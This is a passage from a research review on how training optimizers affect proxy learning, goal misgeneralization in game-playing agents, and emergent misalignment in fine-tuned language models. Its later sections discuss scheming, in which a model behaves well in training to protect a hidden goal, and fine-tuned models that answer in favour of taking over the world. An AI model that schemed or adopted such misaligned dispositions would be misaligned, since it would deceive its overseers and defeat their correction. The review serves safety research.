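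The optimizer's 33.5% concerns which layers account for the forgetting, not how much the network relies on the proxy. The shift between layers can also be small. In a fine-tuned vision transformer with the more frequent proxy, the final layer accounted for 80.6% of the forgetting under AdamW and 84.5% under SGD.

Tsoy and Konstantinov also checked whether these locations help predict where an intervention will work. They changed the learning rate or weight decay in one or two blocks of layers at a time, then fitted a regression to predict the improvement from the encoding and forgetting measures and a few indicators of which layers they had changed. The regression explained 36% of the variation in improvement when they raised the learning rate and 54% when they lowered it, but at most 7% when they changed the weight decay. It explained 32% in a related test where they froze all but one block.

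### How much the optimizer changes the error

The error rates from the same study are more informative about reliance on proxies. The table shows how many percentage points biased training added to the error on clean images for networks trained from scratch with the more frequent proxy.

| Network | Dataset | AdamW | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, faint watermark | 28.4 | 27.0 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, strong watermark | 41.4 | 42.0 |
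| ResNet-18 | Waterbirds | 29.6 | 30.0 |
| ResNet-18 | CelebA | 15.1 | 15.7 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10, faint watermark | 39.4 | 37.4 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10, strong watermark | 50.5 | 50.2 |
| VGG-11 | Waterbirds | 30.3 | 30.3 |
| VGG-11 | CelebA | 14.2 | 13.6 |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10, faint watermark | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10, strong watermark | 44.6 | 31.7 |
| Vision transformer | CelebA | 15.2 | 6.1 |

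In ResNet-18 and VGG-11, both convolutional networks, changing the optimizer never changed the error by more than 2 points. Proxy frequency, pretraining and architecture mattered far more. With the strong watermark and AdamW, making the proxy more frequent raised a ResNet-18's error from 25.6% to 48.4%, and starting from pretrained weights lowered it to 25.3%. Among pretrained networks, the error ranged from 11.6% for ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, to 52.4% for VGG-11.

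The vision transformer gave a different result. Biased training did more harm under AdamW than under SGD in all three comparisons, by 6 to 13 points. On CIFAR-10, this could be because SGD trained the transformer badly, leaving it with an error of about 27% even on clean data. A network that has learned less overall may also have learned less of the proxy. That explanation is less convincing on CelebA, where the clean errors were similar, at 7.1% for AdamW and 8.8% for SGD, but the errors after biased training were 22.3% and 14.9%. So the optimizer's effect can depend on the architecture, and a result from convolutional networks may not hold for the transformers in language models.

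### Differences between identical runs

Two training runs with the same architecture, data and optimizer can still produce different models, because changing the random seed changes the starting weights and the order of the examples. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They trained the same image classifier repeatedly on ImageNet, changing only the seed. The models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images but differed much more on some kinds of corrupted images. Models that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina likewise varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data.

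The seed thus has the most influence on the cases that reveal whether a model relies on a proxy. The training data don't determine what the model should do in those cases, so small random differences early in training can decide it. The gap in worst-group accuracy between one network trained with SGD and one trained with Adam may be no larger than that between two SGD runs with different seeds.

With n runs per optimizer and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ between runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

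√((σ₁² + σ₂²) / n).

In the large-batch Waterbirds comparison by Vasudeva and colleagues, Adam beat SGD by 1.6 points, with spreads of 2.0 points for Adam and 3.3 for SGD. If these are standard deviations from five runs each, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points, so there may be no real difference. Reducing that error to half the measured difference would take about 23 runs per optimizer.

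More runs make it easier to detect an average difference, but they don't make individual runs more alike. On CelebA, Adam beat SGD by an average of 9.6 points, but the spread of its runs was 8.2 points, compared with 1.8 for SGD. If the results follow a bell curve, a single Adam run would still do worse than a single SGD run about one time in eight. An engineer who trains only one model therefore needs to know the spread as well as the average.

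Some of the differences between optimizers in Tsoy and Konstantinov's results are real, and others could be chance. For the ResNet-18 with the faint watermark, AdamW's error after biased training was 2.5 points higher than SGD's, more than four times the standard error. On CelebA, AdamW's error was 0.6 points lower, less than one standard error.

Starting both optimizers from the same weights, as Pascanu and colleagues did, can reduce the noise in a comparison. Reporting only the best run makes chance matter more, because it favours the optimizer whose results vary more, even if the averages are equal. RMSProp's best score on Colored MNIST, for example, was apparently lucky.

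## Whether findings about features carry over to the goals of agents

Almost all comparisons between optimizers so far involve networks that learn from labelled examples. An agent learns from reward and may acquire a proxy goal instead of a proxy feature.

### How learning from reward differs

An agent produces its own training data by acting, whereas a classifier's training set is fixed. What an agent has already learned therefore affects what it can learn next. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin is usually at the right-hand end of the level. If a few training levels put it somewhere else, an agent that has already learned to run right will mostly miss those coins, so it will rarely get the reward that would correct it.

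The reward is also sparse. In CoinRun, the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. Policy gradient methods, a standard way to train agents, make each action more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it, so they can't reinforce an action that the agent never tries.

When a proxy has made a network confidently wrong, the gradient that corrects it can be much smaller for an agent than for a classifier. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. It picks the rewarded action with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), where u is the network's score. The expected reward is p, and its gradient with respect to u is p(1 − p). If a classifier gives the correct label the same probability p, the gradient of its logistic loss has size 1 − p. At p = 0.01, the agent's gradient is about 0.01 and the classifier's is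 0.99.

So confident mistakes can dominate a classifier's gradient but hardly affect an agent's. Adam doesn't remove this difference, because it rescales the step for each weight, not for each situation. But many training algorithms add a bonus for random behaviour, which keeps p from getting too close to zero. Barsbey and colleagues' explanation of why large learning rates reduce reliance on proxies depends on confident mistakes, so it may not carry over to agents. Gradient starvation could carry over, because both gradients vanish as p approaches 1.

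Goals are also harder to measure than features. Researchers can blank out a classifier's proxy, but they have to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, and several goals may fit. Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test that compares how probable an agent's path is under two mixes of policies. The policies in the first mix each pursue some goal, while those in the second are simple and only react to what is in front of them. Under this test, an agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward and its path is, on average, more probable under the first mix.

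One test estimates the probability that a path came from a goal-directed policy. On scripted paths through a 20 × 20 grid, it gave a probability of 0.9999 for a path to the goal's former location and 0.07 for a path that wandered randomly after the starting point had moved. The test needs a list of possible goals and quickly requires too much computation in larger environments, so most experiments rely on the researchers' judgement about which goal fits.

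### Proxy goals in simple games

Langosco and colleagues trained their game-playing agents with PPO, a policy gradient algorithm that limits how much each update changes the agent's behaviour. Training normally lasted 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels. They used Adam in every experiment and didn't compare it with another optimizer.

One CoinRun experiment varied how often the coin appeared at a random place during training. Random placement in 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents skipped the coin in testing, and more randomization reduced it further. Even agents that had only seen the coin at the end of the level missed it somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible coin, so the coin had at least a small influence on them.

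PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value reaching the wall. The two shared their convolutional layers and learned from the same games with the same optimizer. Which proxy an optimizer favours can therefore depend on what the network is learning to output.

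The other games produced different proxies:

- In one maze, a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the cheese moved, the mouse still went to the corner. Agents kept using location even when the cheese had varied within a region around the corner in training, until that region was quite large.
- In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.
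- In a game with keys and chests, only opening chests earned a reward, and each chest used up one key. Agents trained with twice as many chests as keys went out of their way to collect every key when keys were plentiful, although half of them were useless. Some even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display.

The last case has no close counterpart among the classifiers. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned to value keys because they collect keys more often than they open chests. More frequent feedback can therefore make a proxy goal easier to learn, as can simplicity or a stronger signal in the input.

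### Colour, shape and the random seed

The preference for the yellow gem looks like a bias toward colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) examined this preference by training more than 1,000 agents and testing them on over 10 million episodes. The paper first identified a flaw in the original comparison. When the game shrank its images to the size the agent received, lines disappeared about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time.

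They therefore built a simpler 5 × 5 maze with clearly visible objects in pure colours. For the main comparisons they trained 100 agents that differed only in random seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 levels. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

Most agents again preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the line was green, many agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. The reason seems to be how the images encode colour. Each image has a red, a green and a blue channel, and yellow is bright in red and green. To an agent that detects the yellow line through the green channel, a green line looks the same as the line from training, while a red line is much harder to see. The apparent preference for colour over shape therefore depended on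 which channel the agent used.

Further tests on black backgrounds partly supported this explanation. About as many agents preferred a red line as preferred a green one, and many had no strong preference. How much an agent preferred green to red explained 56% of the variation in how much it preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

In the two-layer model of feature learning, suppose the red and green channels carry the same signal, and the network's responses to them start at 0.002 and 0.001. Under gradient descent, each response grows in proportion to its size, so the ratio stays at 2 to 1. Under signGD, the square roots of the responses grow at the same rate, so the ratio falls to about 1.04 to 1 by the time the responses add up to 1. If this applied to agents, those trained with Adam would use both channels almost equally, and the random seed would matter less than under gradient descent.

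The agents without a strong preference fit this prediction, but the others don't. Ramanauskas and Şimşek didn't vary the optimizer, which was presumably Adam because they started from the code and settings of Langosco and colleagues. The model also ignores much of the game, including the colours of the walls and the mouse.

Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one navigated well but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The training task didn't determine what the agents would do in the new situation, as with the classifiers that behaved differently after retraining with another seed.

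This variation makes it hard to compare optimizers. If half of all agents prefer each object, the difference in preference rates between two groups of 100 agents has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. With five agents per optimizer, it is about 32 points, so only a very large effect would be detectable.

### Choosing the levels where the agent does worst

The 2% result in CoinRun suggests that a few informative levels can be enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how many of these levels an agent needs and whether a training method can find them by itself. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still do badly on the true goal.

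Suppose the total reward in a level is always between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy is optimal on the other levels and loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. If training only gets within ε of the best average reward, and α is no larger than ε, training may end with this policy.

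Their alternative uses regret, the gap between the best possible reward in a level and what the agent gets:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

Here V(π; θ) is the expected reward of policy π in level θ, and the maximum is over all policies π′. The goal of minimax training is to minimize the policy's largest regret over all levels. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret in every level. In that case, any policy within ε of the minimax optimum has regret of at most ε in each level, including the distinguishing ones.

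Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that they prove what is possible and don't model inductive bias. But their theorems show that with ordinary training and rare distinguishing levels, both the intended policy and the proxy policy are close enough to optimal to be acceptable. The optimizer may then affect which one the agent learns. If minimax training succeeds, no policy that does badly in distinguishing levels is acceptable, whichever optimizer is used.

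The experiments used three grid worlds. In the first, a piece of cheese is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and in the third, the agent collects keys to open chests. Ordinary training drew levels from a fixed mix. The minimax methods stored levels on which the agent seemed to have high regret and trained on those more often. One of these methods also made edited copies of the stored levels.

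With ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy in the corner and keys-and-chests games until about 10% of the levels distinguished the goal from the proxy. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent this. Training for much longer made the agents only slightly more robust. In the corner game, all the minimax methods kept agents pursuing the cheese when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some worked at even lower shares. The strongest version combined edited levels with an exact calculation of the best possible reward. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

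The exact calculation isn't available in most real tasks, so the practical methods estimated the best possible reward from the best result the agent had achieved in a level. In the keys-and-chests game, this estimate was often too low in distinguishing levels, because agents seldom did well there by chance. The method with edited copies then did worse than ordinary training. All the methods also need distinguishing levels. When there were none, the agent learned the true goal only if the edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. The reward must also be correct in these unusual levels.

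Every run used Adam with the same constant learning rate. These results show that changing the data can turn a proxy goal into the intended one while the optimizer stays the same. They don't show whether another optimizer would need fewer distinguishing levels.

The dish experiment also, in effect, tested feature strength. The researchers put the dish in six identical input channels and the cheese in one because they wanted a clear case of misgeneralization. In a one-layer model, six copies multiply the proxy's influence by six under both gradient descent and signGD, so neither rule would have an advantage.

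### Simple policies first

Langosco and colleagues suggested that agents learn proxy goals partly because those goals are simpler. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea by extending singular learning theory to agents. The theory describes an idealized Bayesian learner that spreads probability over all possible weights and shifts it toward those with low regret as it sees more data.

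After n episodes, the probability near a local minimum of the regret depends on

F = nG + λ log n,

leaving out smaller terms. G is the regret at the minimum, and a lower F means a higher probability. The number λ, called the local learning coefficient, measures complexity. It describes how quickly the volume of nearby weights that do almost as well shrinks as one tightens the meaning of "almost". A small λ means that many nearby weights do nearly as well, so the policy is simple in this sense.

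With little data, the learner may prefer a simple policy with higher regret. As n grows, the first term outweighs the second and a better, more complex policy takes over. If the two policies differ by Δλ in complexity and ΔG in regret, the switch happens at about

n / log n = Δλ / ΔG.

This formula fits well with the results on distinguishing levels. Suppose the proxy policy loses 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing elsewhere, so that ΔG equals the share of distinguishing levels, and let Δλ be 100. The switch then comes after about 9,100 episodes if the share is 10%, and after about 117,000 if it is 1%. The numbers are invented, but they show how a learner could pursue a proxy for a long time but not permanently.

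Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction in an empty grid with a mouse and cheese. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and at a random place in the rest. Agents typically went through three stages. They first moved up or left with equal probability, whatever the situation. Then they headed for the top left corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally, they went straight to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each change, while the estimated λ rose. Across 25 agents, the λ estimate averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

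Stopping training in the second stage would have left an agent with a proxy goal. But when the researchers raised the discount factor, which sets the weight given to later rewards, from 0.98 to 0.99, the agents went directly from the first stage to the third.

The theory concerns a Bayesian learner, and Elliott and colleagues say that its precise relation to SGD remains an open problem. They refer to the training in their experiment as SGD, but their list of settings gives a learning rate for Adam. They didn't vary the optimizer. Since λ depends on the regret and the network but not on the update rule, the theory predicts the same preferences for every optimizer and can't explain any difference there may be between Adam and SGD.

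The experiment still shows that Adam doesn't prevent learning in stages. SignGD learns features more evenly than gradient descent in the two-layer model, but these agents had long plateaus and sudden changes.

### Would training favour a deceptive goal?

A more worrying possibility is that a model understands its training and behaves well only to protect or advance a different goal later. Researchers call this deceptive alignment or scheming. Arguments about it usually refer to SGD and often don't address whether another optimizer would change the conclusion.

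According to one argument, diminishing returns can leave a proxy goal in place. Suppose the proxy leads to the right behaviour in 99% of training situations. Correcting the goal would help only in the remaining 1%, so the gradient toward the correction is weak. A better understanding of the world helps in far more situations and may develop first. Once the model understands what its training rewards, it can behave correctly in the remaining 1% while keeping the proxy goal, which leaves little pressure to change it.

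The first part of this argument depends on the optimizer. If separate weights controlled the goal, they would resemble the weights for a rare feature, which SGD trains slowly. Adam reduces this delay, and with full batches it removes it. But nobody knows whether a large model has separate weights for its goal. If the same weights also serve other purposes, Adam's rescaling would reduce the delay much less.

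The second part doesn't depend on the optimizer in the same way. Once a deceptive model behaves perfectly in training, its goal causes no mistakes, so no optimizer gets a signal to correct it. Adding levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy wouldn't help at that stage either, because the model would do well on them too. The agent in the minimax experiments, a mouse in a maze, has no concept of training, so those experiments are evidence about preventing proxy goals before deception begins.

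Carlsmith, in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, asks whether the order in which goals arise matters. If SGD strongly favours one kind of model, enough training may lead there from any starting point. A schemer can have a simpler goal than a model that seeks reward, because almost any ambitious long-term goal gives it a reason to behave well in training. But it also has to do extra reasoning, such as checking whether now is a good time to defect. Training might therefore turn a schemer into a reward-seeker if speed matters more than simplicity, or do the reverse if simplicity matters more. The order matters only if an early goal can persist through training.

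Evidence from simpler systems is mixed on whether early solutions persist. Elliott and colleagues' agents stopped going to the corner, but most of their training levels placed the cheese at random. Shah and colleagues' classifiers kept their simple shortcut and memorized the exceptions. In *Quintin's Alignment Papers Roundup*, a commentary on 16 papers about the biases of SGD, Quintin reports checking this case with weight decay and up to 2.5 million steps and seeing no late switch to the better feature. A schemer's goal would be especially persistent because the schemer could act to protect it, which none of these systems could do.

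Carlsmith discusses two ways a schemer could arise. In one, the model first acquires an ambitious long-term goal as a by-product of training, and this goal later gives it a reason to scheme. Carlsmith considers the first step one of the weaker parts of the story, because training doesn't obviously reward caring about what happens after an episode ends. Developers could also penalize such goals before the model understands its situation. But they might not think of every harmful goal, and a model that has learned from large amounts of text may understand its situation early.

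In the other, the model understands its training but has a goal that doesn't yet earn the highest reward. SGD then changes the goal to the nearest one that does. Since so many goals would motivate scheming, one of them may be close by. For example, a model whose goal is to get gold coins in the current episode might come to have the goal of getting gold coins for all time. Carlsmith gives two main replies. The first is that training has already been pushing the model toward the intended goal, so that goal may be close too. The second is that SGD moves in small steps, so each step toward scheming would have to increase the reward, and it isn't clear that a partly formed schemer would do better.

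### Which premises depend on the optimizer

Which goal is "nearest" depends directly on the optimizer. Carlsmith describes the nearest goal as roughly the one in the direction where reward increases most steeply, and that direction differs between gradient descent, signGD and spectral descent.

As in the examples with one strong coordinate and many faint ones, gradient descent can favour a change to the goal that uses a single weight with a large gradient, while signGD can favour one that uses many weights with small gradients. We don't know which kind of change would lead toward scheming, so this difference doesn't show that either optimizer is safer.

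The objection about small steps applies to all these optimizers. They all use the gradient at or near the current weights, so they can't direct updates toward a benefit that doesn't appear in their gradients. Momentum or a large learning rate might still carry a model across a short stretch where the reward doesn't improve.

Counting possible goals also mostly doesn't depend on the optimizer, but it isn't enough to show that training will find a schemer. A million long-term goals could together take up less of weight space than one intended goal. In singular learning theory, the volume of weights that produce a policy matters, rather than the number of goals one can describe. Elliott and colleagues suggest that a general habit of acquiring resources could be simpler in this sense than many policies tailored to separate tasks, but their experiment doesn't test that.

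The premise about simplicity is the hardest to connect with research on optimizers. In the theorems about gradient descent and Muon, the strength of features determines the order in which a model learns them, and a goal that is short to describe in words isn't necessarily a strong feature. A goal like "maximize gold coins" may be simple to state but require a large part of the network to represent.

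Quintin raises a similar problem with the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a network as linear in its weights around their current values. Researchers can use it to rank functions by how easily the network would learn them. They mostly compare functions by frequency, meaning how rapidly a function's output varies with its input, because nobody knows how to express values or deception in the same terms. Quintin finds one account of why SGD and Adam have different biases fairly plausible, but expects many biases to come from complex interactions between the architecture, data and training process.

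Despite this problem, Quintin doesn't dismiss the research. A network's kernel changes during training to fit the task, so a pretrained language model's kernel may make meaningful behaviours easier to learn than a new network's does. Quintin considers pretrained language models the best place to look for a link between these mathematical biases and behaviours like deception, although their kernels would be very difficult to measure.

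## What fine-tuned language models show

Most networks in the experiments described so far started from random weights and had to learn their features in training. A pretrained language model already has features for medicine, politeness, deceit and much else. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, mostly changes how much the model uses these features.

In the two-layer model of feature learning, what a model learned earlier can matter more than how strong a feature is in the new data. In the earlier example, gradient descent had half learned a feature of strength 2 at t ≈ 3.8 and one of strength 1 at t ≈ 6.9. If pretraining has already raised the weaker feature's response to 0.2, that feature reaches the halfway point at t = ln(1/0.2 − 1) = ln 4 ≈ 1.4, well before the stronger one.

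### A broad disposition from narrow data

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, including answers about wanting to take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is a useful test case because the training data fit both a rule about code and a rule about behaving badly in general, and nothing in the data distinguishes the two.

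In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why models learn the general rule. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't produce a model that gave bad advice only on medicine. When one-sixth of the mix was bad medical advice, the model still became generally misaligned. Reducing that share enough to prevent this left a model that gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

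The researchers then added a penalty to the training loss to keep the model's answers on other subjects close to those of the original model. The penalty used the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. With this penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. So the model could learn the narrow rule of giving bad advice only about medicine, but it didn't learn that rule in ordinary training.

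To compare the two solutions, they trained small additions to one layer of a 48-layer model. One was a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the layer's activations whatever the input. The others were low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave a weight matrix W₀ frozen and add a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + c B A.

Here c is a constant, and the rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. They used ranks of 1 and 32. A single vector can hold very little new information, so it must work mainly by activating something the later layers already respond to.

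Soligo and colleagues call a solution efficient if it reaches a low loss with small weights. They scaled each addition up and down and measured the training loss at each size. The general solution usually did best at a smaller size than the narrow one, and its loss was lower even when both were at their best sizes. To measure stability, they replaced the trained weights x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y,

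where y is random noise perpendicular to x and ε sets how much of it to mix in. The narrow solution's loss rose faster at every noise level, for the steering vector and both adapters.

Finally, they started from the narrow solution, removed the KL penalty and kept training. The steering vector and the adapters all reverted to the general solution, and the model became broadly misaligned again.

Unlike in cases where two solutions fit the data equally well, the general solution here has a lower training loss, which favours it under any optimizer. Its advantage from being smaller could depend more on the optimizer, because gradient descent, Adam and Muon favour solutions that are small in different norms.

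The general rule fits the medical data better, which is odd because it contains nothing extra about medicine. The researchers tentatively suggest that this is because the narrow model must distinguish medical questions from others, and the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the narrow model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.99 on 99 medical questions and 0.001 on one that it misclassifies as non-medical. Its average loss is about 0.079. A model that always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.95 has a lower loss, about 0.051, although its average probability is also lower. One objection is that the narrow model could treat every doubtful question as medical, which would avoid the penalty without producing answers in favor of taking over the world.

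To explain why a language model has such a convenient representation of general misbehaviour, we need to look at pretraining. Soligo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on different harmful datasets led to the same direction in the model's activations. They also found that this direction influenced pretraining-like text more than the narrow direction did.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences and varied its pretraining. Each task had two valid answers, one of which they designated as misaligned. After teaching the model the aligned answers, they fine-tuned it on misaligned answers to one task in one domain. Misalignment spread further from tasks the model had learned well. For a hard task, it also spread further when pretraining had included more misaligned examples.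 In larger language models, they found that misalignment transferred more between prompts with the same task, such as tutoring, than between prompts on the same topic, such as medicine.

### Learning rate schedules and the length of training

If a narrow solution exists, a different way of training might find it without a special penalty. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune one 32-billion-parameter model on one dataset of risky financial advice with 29 different learning rate schedules. Some schedules lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, with or without restarts, and others raised and lowered it in cycles.

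They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest difference in scores. On a 100-point harmlessness scale, this difference was 17 points with the 24 questions from the original research, but only about 4 with 200 general questions and 2 with 320 questions about harmful behaviour. The 29 runs form 406 pairs, so the largest difference partly reflects noise, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. Training loss was a much better guide to a run's score, with a correlation of 0.75 on the 320 questions.

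The schedules may not have been different enough to test the idea well. Cyclic schedules with the same learning rate had nearly identical loss curves, and the cosine runs converged to similar losses. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues say all the runs may have ended at the same minimum. They also varied only the schedule, so their result is little evidence about the effect of changing the optimizer.

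The length of training had a clearer effect in Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). They fine-tuned 12 open models of 4 billion to 671 billion parameters on insecure code. To separate emergent misalignment from general damage from fine-tuning, they compared each model with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. Only two of the largest models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned than their copies with both random seeds. Three others showed the effect with only one seed. Across the 12 models and GPT-4o, the correlation between size and the strength of the effect was 0.67.

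Schreiber and Goldstein then examined checkpoints from the 40 training steps. In the seven runs with emergent misalignment, the model had learned 93% of the coding task on average by the last checkpoint without a significant effect. One DeepSeek-V3.1 run reached this point after eight steps. Stopping there kept at least 90% of the task performance in five of the seven runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two. They had no checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they lowered its learning rate to 3% of the default. This kept 97.7% of the task performance and removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

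By contrast, early stopping lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, where the network learned the proxy first. The fine-tuned language models learned the narrow task before the broad disposition.

This order doesn't hold for every dataset. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, on average after only 38.6% of the task, and no checkpoint avoided misalignment while keeping 90% of the task. They think this is because bad medical advice is much closer than insecure code to their test's questions about harm. Soligo and colleagues also used medical advice, so their results don't conflict with the low rate for code.

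A checkpoint that shows no significant effect on the ordinary questions may still have changed in ways those questions don't detect. With adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, but the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 got worse only about as much as its copy trained on secure code.

These results can be reconciled with the finding that misalignment tracks training loss, because a model that has mostly learned the task can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident, as classifiers do. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) also suggests that the length of training matters. Its method, which penalizes changes in selected internal features to prevent emergent misalignment, worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned with further training.

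Some apparent effects of training come from accidental properties of the data. Initial experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggested that a handful of good examples could erase misalignment almost at once, but most of this effect came from differences in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. A comparison of optimizers on this kind of data would also need to control for response length, since models trained with one optimizer might just learn length faster than models trained with another.

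### Fine-tuning with a different optimizer

*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) did vary the optimizer. Most open models were pretrained with Adam, and earlier work had found that fine-tuning them with Muon gives worse results. Qu and colleagues pretrained two language models with 561 million parameters, one with Adam and one with Muon, then fine-tuned each on Wikipedia text with the two optimizers separately. They searched over learning rates and averaged results over three seeds. The table shows perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) as a fraction of its value before fine-tuning, so lower is better.

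| Fine-tuning | Pretrained with Muon | Pretrained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, Muon | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| All weights, Adam | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| LoRA, Muon | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| LoRA, Adam | 0.733 | 0.721 |

When fine-tuning changed all the weights, each model did best with the optimizer used to pretrain it. When the optimizers differed, the best learning rate was also lower, which suggests that large updates do more damage then.

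Qu and colleagues attribute this to implicit bias. They prove that in a simple regression problem, signGD finds the solution that keeps the largest weight as small as possible, while idealized Muon finds the one with the smallest spectral norm. In the earlier example about noise in images, these are (1.67, 1.67) and (2, 1), respectively. In their pretraining runs, Muon also spread the strength of the attention weights over more directions. Fine-tuning with an optimizer that pushes weights toward a different structure could disturb what the model learned in pretraining.

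They tested this with Llama 2-7B, which was pretrained with Adam. After fine-tuning all its weights on mathematics, accuracy on school-level problems was 61.7% with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. Average accuracy on commonsense questions, which the fine-tuning data didn't cover, fell from 63.5% to 56.8% with Adam and to 55.4% with Muon, so the Muon model learned less and forgot more. On mathematics and code, Muon also turned the weights further from their pretrained direction, with a cosine distance 5.6 to 7.4 times as large as Adam's.

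Low-rank adapters (LoRA), which limit how far the weights can move, reduced the mismatch. In the smaller models, the gap in perplexity shrank by 39% after pretraining with Muon and by 78% after pretraining with Adam. The 78% figure is less impressive than it sounds, since that gap was tiny to begin with and shrank because LoRA worsened Adam's result more than Muon's. The result for Llama on mathematics is more convincing, because LoRA raised Muon's accuracy to 59.6% while lowering Adam's to the same level. At high ranks, where LoRA resembles ordinary fine-tuning, Muon's accuracy on mathematics fell again.

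Qu and colleagues measured perplexity, task accuracy and forgetting, none of which shows whether a model learned the intended goal or a proxy. But the mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers would complicate an experiment on goals. If a model pretrained with Adam showed less emergent misalignment after fine-tuning with Muon, it might have learned a narrower rule, or it might just have learned the harmful task less well. Such an experiment would need models pretrained with each optimizer, compared at equal task performance.

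### Proxies in preference training

Developers also fine-tune language models on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred. Length, flattery or formatting may go along with the preferred response, so a model can learn these proxies instead of quality. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed it for a simplified model whose preferences depend linearly on fixed features. The loss for one pair is

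−log σ(β θ · Δφ),

where Δφ is the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected responses, θ is the change in the model's weights since the start of DPO, β sets how closely the model should stay to its starting point, and σ is the logistic function. For small scores, the loss is lowest when

Σ θ = (2/β) μ.

Here μ is the average of Δφ, and Σ is the matrix of average products of its entries. A proxy generally gets a nonzero weight if preferred responses have more of it on average, or if it correlates with the features that determine quality. Both are properties of the data source, so more comparisons from that source don't remove the weight.

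Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in the proxy. Either response is equally likely to be labeled "preferred", so a model that uses the proxy gains nothing on these pairs and is penalized when it is confidently wrong. Suppose β = 1, the average differences are 0.1 for quality and 0.05 for the proxy, and Σ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The weights are then 0.2 on quality and 0.1 on the proxy. Adding one tie per comparison, with an average squared proxy difference of 1, doubles the proxy's diagonal entry in Σ. This reduces the proxy's weight to 0.05 and leaves the weight on quality at 0.2.

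Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, worked out which ties help most. In the linear model, a tie has no effect if the model already scores both responses equally. A larger difference in scores gives a stronger correction, though for some ties the correction points the wrong way. They prove that, under a bell-curve assumption about the ties, picking those with the largest score differences gives the greatest expected reduction among rules that use only the scores. Picking ties this way resembles the minimax training of agents, which chose levels where the agent seemed to do worst.

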